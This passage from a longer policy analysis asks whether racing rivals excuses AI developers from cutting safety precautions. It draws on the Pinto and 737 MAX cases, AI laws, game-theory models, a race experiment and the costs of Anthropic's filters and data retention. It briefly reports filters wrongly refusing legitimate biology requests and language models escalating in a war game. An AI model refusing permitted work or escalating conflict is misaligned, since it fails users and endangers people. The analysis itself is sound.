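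At a separate criminal trial, where a jury acquitted Ford, an expert for the prosecution said that the Pinto's bumper was about the same as those of three competing cars and that they were all bad. Under the ruling on the tugs, the rivals' bad bumpers wouldn't have excused Ford. One of those three competitors, the Chevrolet Vega, passed fuel-system crash tests that the Pinto failed, so competition hadn't made a safer tank impossible.

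Viscusi thinks the case also did lasting damage to how companies think about safety. Juries punished Ford, Chrysler and General Motors for weighing costs against lives, and he argues that the companies stopped doing such analyses in response. When a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars caused at least thirteen deaths, a 315-page investigative report prepared for the company mentioned no safety study of the switch. Staff had learned to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi's explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since a company may also avoid such analyses because acting on the results would be expensive. An AI developer that writes down a 1-in-10,000 estimate and releases its system anyway takes the same legal risk as Ford did, and developers will have a reason not to make such estimates if courts treat them as evidence of guilt.

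### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software reacted to a single faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had developed the MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus model, and it attracted airlines by telling them that pilots who already flew older 737s wouldn't need simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if those pilots did need it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the MAX as a precedent for the AI race and says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

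Competition explains Boeing's concealment better than it explains the software's design. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down anything that might lead regulators to demand simulator training, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about how the software worked. Making the software depend on one sensor was also a design error, which engineers can make even when their company has no rival. Boeing's engineers had underestimated how hard it would be for pilots to respond when the sensor failed.

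In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than a second sensor and some simulator sessions. That comparison benefits from hindsight, as Viscusi says of juries who compare a dead passenger with a part that cost a few dollars. Boeing should have weighed the precautions against the probability of a crash as it stood before the aircraft flew, but by hiding the software's behaviour it made that probability harder for anybody else to estimate.

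The case also shows the risk of relying on regulation. Aircraft makers already worked under detailed safety rules, and the authorities had to approve each new model, but Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work on the government's behalf. Boeing and Airbus were nominally held to the same standard, but competition gave Boeing a reason to get around it.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 holds large developers to the safety plans they publish and fines them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As the legislature first passed it, the act would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and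 a judge could have used the Hand formula to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The version the governor agreed to follows California's approach instead. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A company that sells one model nationwide may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks to the public, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

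None of these laws gives a ratio of cost to benefit, so a developer can't use them to decide whether it must accept a $500 million delay. Obeying them may not be enough, either. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that regulators often find a product defective even though it meets federal standards, and people injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence.

### Whether a common rule makes precautions cheaper

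A precaution costs a developer less if its rivals have to take it too. Suppose $350 million of the $500 million cost of delay comes from losing customers to a rival. If the law makes every rival wait equally long, the developer keeps those customers and loses only the $150 million from late sales. The Hand formula still doesn't require the delay, because that cost exceeds the expected saving of $100 million. But the cost is now one and a half times the saving instead of five times, so even a disproportion factor of two would require the delay. If lost customers accounted for $420 million of the original cost, the same law would reduce the cost to $80 million, and the Hand formula would require the delay too.

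A legal rule works only if breaking it costs more than it saves. When General Motors failed to report its faulty ignition switch, regulators imposed the maximum fine, $35 million. Viscusi calculates that $118 million would have been appropriate for the thirteen deaths. The gap is much wider between SB 53's $1 million penalty and a delay that costs $500 million, although a developer caught breaking the law would also lose customers' trust. The European maximum of 3% of revenue could be large enough to deter, since a company with $50 billion in revenue would face a fine of $1.5 billion.

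The rule also has to demand the same thing of every developer. Under SB 53, a company that promises more has more to comply with, so a developer that expects a close race might promise less. Rivals that don't sell in California or Europe escape those laws, and a law that covers only the largest companies may let a smaller one catch up while the larger ones wait.

Companies may also put off a precaution until the law requires it. According to Tamura, Ford's managers discussed a report in April 1971 on what a proposed fuel-safety standard would cost the company and how much it could save by delaying even minimal changes. Those savings came from cheaper production, so the report doesn't prove that Ford was waiting for its rivals. But it suggests that a proposed law can lead a company to delay a repair it could already make, and that announcing a safety rule years in advance may therefore leave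 people at risk in the meantime.

A rule that binds every developer helps most with routine precautions, such as monitors on test machines, because all of them have to pay for those. It helps much less with the two-month repair. If the law forbids releasing any system that lets users break into other people's computers, and only one developer's system has that fault, only that developer has to wait, and the rival seven weeks behind can still overtake it. But the law would give every developer a reason to look for such faults earlier, when a repair might take a week and nobody would lose the lead by making it.

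## Models and experiments on racing and safety

When no law binds its rivals, a developer has to guess what they will do, and its best choice may depend on that guess. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, can show when a developer should expect to lose by taking precautions. Researchers have also begun to run experiments on how people behave in such races.

### A game with two developers

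Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each decides at the start whether to be careful or careless. The winner's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careless and a 5% chance if it was careful. A disaster leaves both developers with nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If both are careful, each expects half of 95, or 47.5. If both are careless, each expects half of 80, or 40, so both would prefer a careful race. Whether they get one depends on *q*, the probability that a careless developer beats a careful one. Against a careful rival, a careless developer expects 80 × *q*, which is more than 47.5 only if *q* is above about 0.59. Against a careless rival, a careful developer expects 95 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 40 only if *q* is below about 0.58.

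Below 0.58, then, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though the careless developer would win slightly more often. Above 0.59, carelessness is better whatever the rival does, so two self-interested developers get 40 each, when both would get 47.5 by being careful. Between the two figures, each does best by making the same choice as the other.

How much a developer gives up through restraint depends on how much faster it could go by neglecting safety. If *q* is 0.55, a developer facing a careless rival earns 42.75 by being careful and 40 by being careless, so restraint leaves it better off. Restraint lowers its payoff by 11.5 if *q* is 0.7 and by 30.5 if *q* is 0.9. A developer that blames competition for a missing precaution should be able to give a rough value of *q* for that precaution. Putting a monitor on a test machine probably changes the odds very little, but the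 two-month repair changes them a lot when a rival is seven weeks behind.

The result also depends on the loser getting nothing. Suppose instead that the winner gets 60 and the runner-up 40, unless there is a disaster. Carelessness is then the better choice against a careful rival only if *q* is above 0.95, and care is the better choice against a careless rival if *q* is below 0.68. This version seems closer to the market of 2026, in which several developers earn billions and early leads haven't lasted. A developer that expects the first company to automate AI research to keep its lead permanently would think the original version more accurate.

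### Close rivals and hostile ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

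Suppose *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the cut only adds risk. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

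*s* = μ / (*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. When μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 run a 50% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, they take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
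|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

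The effect of enmity is a problem for the lesser-evil argument. A developer that uses the argument may persuade itself and its staff that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and in this model that belief leads teams to drop precautions. A developer that accepts its rival's aims but distrusts the rival's precautions has a similar incentive to drop its own, because it also thinks a great deal depends on winning. The belief may still be true, but spreading it makes the race more dangerous if rivals come to feel the same way.

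The version in which everyone knows all the capabilities supports a different claim, that a lead allows more safety. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 at an enmity of 1 and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5. A leader can therefore take more precautions if it widens its lead or makes its rival less afraid of losing.

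The model's oddest result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, but a team that knows nothing has to allow for the chance that it is far ahead or hopelessly behind. This need not contradict Saunders's advice to keep accurate information about rivals, because he was worried about unchecked assumptions, and the uninformed teams in the model weigh every possible gap by its probability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build, an effect the model omits.

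In the model, each unit of safety slows development by the same amount, so no precaution adds a lot of safety for little delay. Its pessimistic results are therefore better evidence about long delays than about basic safety duties.

### When carelessness spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race each other in pairs and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earns more, instead of calculating their best choice. Some always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. In each round, acting safely slightly reduces a developer's earnings and advances it one step. Acting unsafely avoids that loss and advances it 1.5 steps, but may lead to a setback that wipes out its earnings.

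In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. If two safe players each earn 1 per round, two unsafe players each earn 1.5 multiplied by the probability of avoiding a setback, because they finish 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3, multiplied by the same probability, while the safe player gets almost nothing.

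Each player earns 1 if everyone plays safe and an average of 1.5 × (1 − *p*) if everyone plays unsafe, where *p* is the probability of a setback. Players are therefore better off all playing safe if *p* is above 0.33. If a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent, then over one race against each, safe play earns 1 and unsafe play earns an average of 4.5 × (1 − *p*), so safe play spreads only if *p* is above 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range from 0.33 to 0.78 the dilemma zone, because unsafe play spreads even though it leaves players worse off. Rules that enforce safety help in this range. Above it they are unnecessary, because players are safe anyway, and below it they would leave players worse off.

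The advice against regulating when the setback probability is below 33% holds only if nobody outside the race gets hurt. At 30%, two unsafe players earn 1.05 each instead of 1, and even modest harm to outsiders would outweigh such a small gain. Han and colleagues find the same boundaries when the racers share the damage, but this still leaves out people who aren't racing, such as the owners of the servers at Hugging Face.

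Copying an opponent's last move works well in many repeated games but achieves little in a short race. By the time the copier reacts, the unsafe player is half a step ahead and goes on to win. Adding racers increases the danger because at least one is likely to be careless, and with enough teams, even a high risk of setbacks no longer keeps players careful.

In a very long race, income from each round matters more than the final prize. Safe players and copiers then do well, and the outcome depends mostly on how often unsafe players get caught and lose a round's income. Under some conditions, players are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk there. AI developers earn money from every release, so their race resembles the long one in some respects, but developers who think the decisive system is a year or two away believe they are in a short one.

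A developer that copies its rival punishes carelessness by becoming careless too. A pause that lasts only while rivals also pause depends on a similar threat. But when the threat is to drop basic precautions, strangers suffer along with the rival, so a developer that owes them those precautions can't justifiably use this strategy.

### Helping careful rivals and slowing careless ones

A developer can also respond by trying to change how fast its rivals move. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds players who always act safely and give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe opponent or speed up a safe one. A company could slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. It could help a careful one by sharing knowledge or lending staff.

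Punishment works even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival, provided the slowdown is large enough to stop both. Neither then wins the prize, so carelessness gains nothing. The punisher can compete successfully with unsafe players wherever the setback probability is above 0.33, which eliminates the dilemma zone. However, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking below 0.33, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

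Rewards avoid that problem, but they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the threshold above which the giver does better than an unsafe player falls from 0.78 to 0.44. If the recipient gains only as much as the giver loses, the threshold stays at 0.78. Generous players remain rare because they do worse than safe players who accept help but never offer it. They still help safety spread while they last.

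Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are better when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishments are better when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. For a single developer, the more useful finding may be that it can do more with its position than hold back. A developer that has decided to give up two weeks could use them to help another careful company with its tests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went much further and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

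### When trust makes care worthwhile

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, ask what would lead companies to be careful out of self-interest. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Care is its better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is what the developer earns if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if only the developer is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is.

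In the two-developer game, when *q* is 0.7, the four values are 47.5, 28.5, 56 and 40. Carelessness earns more against either kind of rival, so no amount of trust makes care worthwhile. If the courts made the winner pay 100 to the victims of any disaster it caused, the value of a careless win would fall from 80 to 60, and that of a careful win from 95 to 90. The four values would become 45, 27, 42 and 30, and care would be the better choice if *p* were above one half. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore make a developer careful only if it thought its rival would probably be careful too.

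According to the inequality, cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more when all are careful, lose less when they alone are careful, profit less from exploiting a careful rival, or suffer more when everyone is careless. Lawsuits encourage cooperation mainly through the last two. Customers who pay extra for a safe product make it more rewarding to be careful, whatever the rival does.

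Askell and colleagues think other industries avoid a race to the bottom because law, regulators and customers make companies pay for more of the harm they do. Drug makers also gain by being first, but they can't skip the trials. These pressures are weaker on AI developers because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, and many of the people harmed aren't customers. An industry can also try to police itself. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and observers generally rate it above the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

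Trust also depends on what companies reveal. Askell and colleagues want developers to be open about their intentions and conduct, while Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger. A developer could follow both by telling its rivals how it tests and contains its systems but not how capable its latest system is. This is difficult in practice, since the result of a test for hacking ability also shows how capable the system is.

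Askell and colleagues describe several limits to the argument. The advantage of being first may be small, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may have no end point, which helps, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. Companies may also neglect safety without deciding to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. The Hugging Face break-in raised both problems. OpenAI's failure was partly an oversight, and a rival would have struggled to know whether to treat it as a broken promise or an accident.

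### A race between strangers for small sums

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who was lead author on the two simulation papers, tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Their average age was 28.5, half were women, and 44% were South African. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

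In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

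Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The next table gives the points a player could expect from making the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
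|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

In the two riskier groups, a player who expected a consistently safe rival did better by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe. But a player could gain by mixing the two. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even when the maximum risk was 90%.

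Both of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected people to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%, practically no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 is usually considered small). They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict who would be unsafe, but it didn't.

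At a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The standardised difference from the other two groups was about a third and just reached statistical significance. (One caption in the paper reverses the difference.) But the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

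Participants clearly took more risk than was in their interest. Someone who chose Unsafe 56% of the time at a maximum risk of 90% and then won had about an even chance of losing everything. The simulations also did badly at 90%, where the researchers' version of the model predicts almost no unsafe play if players copy success closely. The model matched the data best with weak copying and a lot of random behaviour.

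The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after a rival had done so, equivalent to a 70% chance instead of a 50% chance. This is the strongest finding, but it isn't secure. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large as in the comparable regression and narrowly missed significance. Some pairs may have contained two reckless people, which could also produce this pattern.

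The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In one regression, each step that a participant had fallen behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (*p* = 0.048). Leaving out one variable, the participant's first move, raised the *p*-value to 0.113, and in a simpler regression the estimate had the opposite sign. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again when they were further ahead. So the experiment gives some reason to think that unsafe choices spread from one player to the other, but little reason to think that falling behind causes them.

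The experiment also can't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. Only the players were at risk, and they stood to lose just a few pounds. People might take more care if strangers could get hurt, or less if someone else would bear the loss.

Other research gives more support to the idea that trailing competitors gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han report that in earlier laboratory contests, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. The economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt, and found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those far behind took fewer. This suggests that the idea applies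 better to a second-place company that is a few weeks behind than to one that is a year behind.

In a comparable game in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries in a war game, and all five tended to escalate and build up arms. Those models are long out of date, and the game was about weapons rather than precautions, so the result is weak evidence of how a developer's board would behave.

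### Whether a prediction can be an excuse

Even if the models are right that most developers in a close race will cut corners, doing so may still be wrong. Economists can predict that more people will evade tax when audits become rare, but the prediction doesn't excuse anyone who does. Nor does the experiment support a developer's claim that nobody in its place would have done otherwise, since participants in the two riskier groups chose Safe about 44% of the time.

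The models predict what a developer will do if it cares only about its own results. The two-developer game shows how far that choice can be from what the developer owes to others. Suppose the rival is careless and a disaster would also harm strangers. The table compares what a developer loses by being careful alone with how much its care reduces the chance of disaster. Dividing the loss by that reduction gives the harm to strangers above which the Hand formula would require care.

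| *q* | Cost of being careful alone | Fall in the chance of disaster | Harm above which care is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 points | 33 |
| 0.7 | 11.5 | 4.5 points | 256 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 3 points | 700 |
| 0.9 | 30.5 | 1.5 points | 2,033 |

In all four rows, a self-interested developer would be careless. But if *q* is 0.7 and the prize is worth $10 billion, under the formula the developer must be careful whenever a disaster would do more than about $26 billion of damage to strangers. This threshold is generous to the developer, because it counts the full $1.15 billion the developer loses by being careful but ignores the $1.6 billion rise in the rival's expected earnings. The two companies together therefore earn more when one of them is careful.

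The case for holding back is weaker in the last row. When neglecting safety nearly guarantees victory, a careful developer usually loses, the careless rival releases its system anyway, and the sacrifice prevents little harm. The formula would require the sacrifice only if the harm to strangers were more than twenty times the prize. Hobbes's worry about keeping rules when others do not has some force here, but much less in the first row, where a developer gives up 2 out of 40 and cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 14%.

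Predictions can still matter to a moral judgement. If rivals are likely to copy a careless move, as the experiment suggests, a developer that drops a precaution is responsible for some of the carelessness that follows as well as its own. If developers predictably cut corners whenever *q* is high, legislators who leave *q* high share the blame for what happens. The developer then has a complaint against the legislators, but not against the people its system harms.

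## What particular safety measures cost

Whether a careful developer loses the race depends on how much time and money its precautions take. Developers have published some figures on this, mostly for their own precautions, and outsiders have checked few of them.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that compares AI systems, found that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch isn't one of the competitors, although OpenAI paid for one of its mathematics tests. The length of a stay can overstate the leader's advantage if a rival is still testing an equally good system, or understate it if the leader has a better system it hasn't released.

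Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a developer's own filters can achieve. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives Epoch's estimate that these models trail closed ones by about four months, so criminals may be able to get a similar system without filters within months.

A late release is expensive because new models bring in most of the revenue. Anthropic reported in its public offering filing that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. If a model would otherwise sell for six months before its successor replaces it, releasing it seven weeks late cuts its time on sale by about 27%, assuming the successor still arrives on time.

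According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take them. The warning contains no number, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic expects to lose days or months.

### Filters

A safety filter is a program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. It uses computing power and sometimes blocks people who meant no harm.

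*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later the company reported on a redesign in which one filter reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more computing. This version added about 1% to the computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. All these figures are Anthropic's own, since the outsiders who spent thousands of hours trying to break the filters tested only how well they worked.

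Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If half of that spending went on answering customers, the original filters would have added about $1.06 billion to its costs, or 6.5% of revenue, and the redesigned ones about $45 million, or 0.3%.

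Wrongful refusals that average one request in 2,000 can still be a serious problem for some customers. When the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's record in October 2026, Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, which Zvi reprinted. Amodei says that the biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. He gives no refusal rate. But suppose biologists make 1% of all requests and receive nearly all the wrongful refusals. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filters wrongly refuse about 5% of biologists' requests, which could be enough to make a laboratory switch suppliers.

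The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filters block fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure presumably comes from Anthropic, since only Anthropic sees the traffic. It isn't comparable with one request in 2,000, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocked users were presumably trying to do harm. It is more useful as an upper limit on the share of sessions that the filters wrongly interrupt.

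Waiting for a filter to be ready sets a developer back more than running it does. Amodei says Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* puts the delay at two months because it counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview, not from when Anthropic first had the model. Even two months is longer than the median stay at the top. Anthropic also used the time to let selected partners repair their software, so the filters account for only part of the wait.

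### Testing and what it may find

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed testers, reported that some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests quicker. The evaluation group METR had access to o3 for three weeks before its release and called its findings preliminary.

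Three weeks of testing is 43% of a seven-week lead, but it need not delay the release by three weeks. Testers can start on an early version while engineers work on speed, pricing and the product around it. The tests delay the release only if they continue after everything else is ready. However, the released version may behave differently from the one tested, so a developer that wants reliable results has to leave some time to test the finished model.

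A bad result on a safety test costs a developer much more than the test itself. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that Anthropic checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the results may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold the model. He wants boards, before they approve a launch, to ask their finance chiefs what a 90-day delay would cost. The answer should cover which computing bills would continue, what the company has promised its customers, and what would happen to its cash and to executives' pay. Sharma offers 90 days as a stress test rather than a standard.

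Anthropic could pay for such a delay. It had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Zvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. If it lost an entire quarter's revenue while its bills continued, it would still have about $115 billion. In practice it would lose much less, because customers could keep using the older models. Its contracts for chips and servers are a heavier burden. They total at least $417 billion, or roughly $10 billion to $15 billion every 90 days if spread evenly over seven to ten years. But Anthropic would owe this money with or without a delay, and it could use much of the capacity for existing customers or research.

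A 90-day delay would therefore mainly threaten Anthropic's position, because it is nearly twice as long as the median stay at the top. A smaller developer with six months of cash might risk both losing its position and running out of money, so its claim that it cannot afford to wait would deserve closer examination.

### Security, containment and disclosure

Anthropic said in 2024 that, by its own count, about 8% of its employees worked on security or something close to it. If that share still held in September 2026, when the company employed about 5,300 people, about 424 of them did such work. If each cost $1 million a year, including shares, the total would be $424 million, or 1.2% of the $35 billion the company earned in the preceding twelve months. Any company with valuable secrets and customers' data to guard would need most of these employees, so only part of that expense belongs to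 safety.

Security measures can also delay development. Anthropic revealed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay comes before the developer has a model to sell, and it may push back every later step. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI could have done much of its five-week extension of monitoring alongside other work.

Reporting risks truthfully takes little time by comparison. The main safety document for Fable 5 is 319 pages long. If 50 people spent a month on it, that would be about four person-years of work, or less than 0.1% of what Anthropic's staff do in a year. They need not delay a release if they write while others test the model.

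Disclosure exposes a developer to a different harm, bad publicity, because customers and critics read what it discloses. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers who read the Fable 5 document found a guardrail that operated without users' knowledge, and that their complaints led Anthropic to be more open about it. The company would have avoided that week of bad publicity by hiding the guardrail better, but also by telling users about it from the start, since the complaints were largely about the silence.

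### Customers who object to monitoring

The best-documented loss of goodwill came from a rule about storing data. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep everything customers sent to its Fable and Mythos models, and every reply, for 30 days so that it could spot attacks that no single exchange would reveal. Until then, many businesses had used AI under contracts that barred the supplier from keeping any of their data.

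According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that its data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Competitors did not follow, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, told investors that he expected Anthropic to change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch*, which quotes him, calls the rule a big unforced error.

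Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement within three months. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 1 September, promised a system that would keep the data on cloud servers under the customer's control. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. Anthropic said it had consulted more than 100 customers and, as quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that many, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention". An early version of the system arrived in late November. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of an attack, and the company expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage.

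It is hard to say how much revenue the original retention rule cost Anthropic. The company's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Zvi lists the rule among the reasons, along with customers' dislike of several Opus models and OpenAI's impressive new model, Astra. One percent of third-quarter revenue was $168 million, so even a small share of the slowdown would have cost more than running the new filters.

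The same precaution therefore required a large sacrifice in one design and apparently a small one in another. Under the second design, Anthropic still gives up some control, because when the software finds a suspicious pattern, Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the data behind it, and the customer decides what to do. The design also took most of the year's most competitive months to build, and during that time some customers' data wasn't retained, so Anthropic had less to search. A developer could avoid much of this by looking for the less demanding design before announcing the more demanding one.

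Amodei's list contains other lost sales that shouldn't count towards the price of the basic safety duties. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which he says has cost it significant short-term business. It also refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded in February by ordering federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Both refusals may be admirable, but a company could test, contain and filter its models without making either. Zvi agrees that the items on Amodei's list were costly, though he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act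 as it did.

### The share of computing that goes to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent systems. Fortune reported the following year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to that amount. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the same amount would be a much lower share of the computing power OpenAI had later. A promised percentage is also of little use unless somebody outside the company can see where the computing power goes.

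If progress rose in proportion to the computing spent on research, a developer that kept such a promise by moving 5% of that computing to safety would lose 5% of each year's progress, or about two and a half weeks. Moving 13.5% would use up a seven-week lead within a year. These estimates are pessimistic, because progress probably rises more slowly than computing does. Some safety research also makes products better, since customers want models that follow instructions.

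### When safety pays

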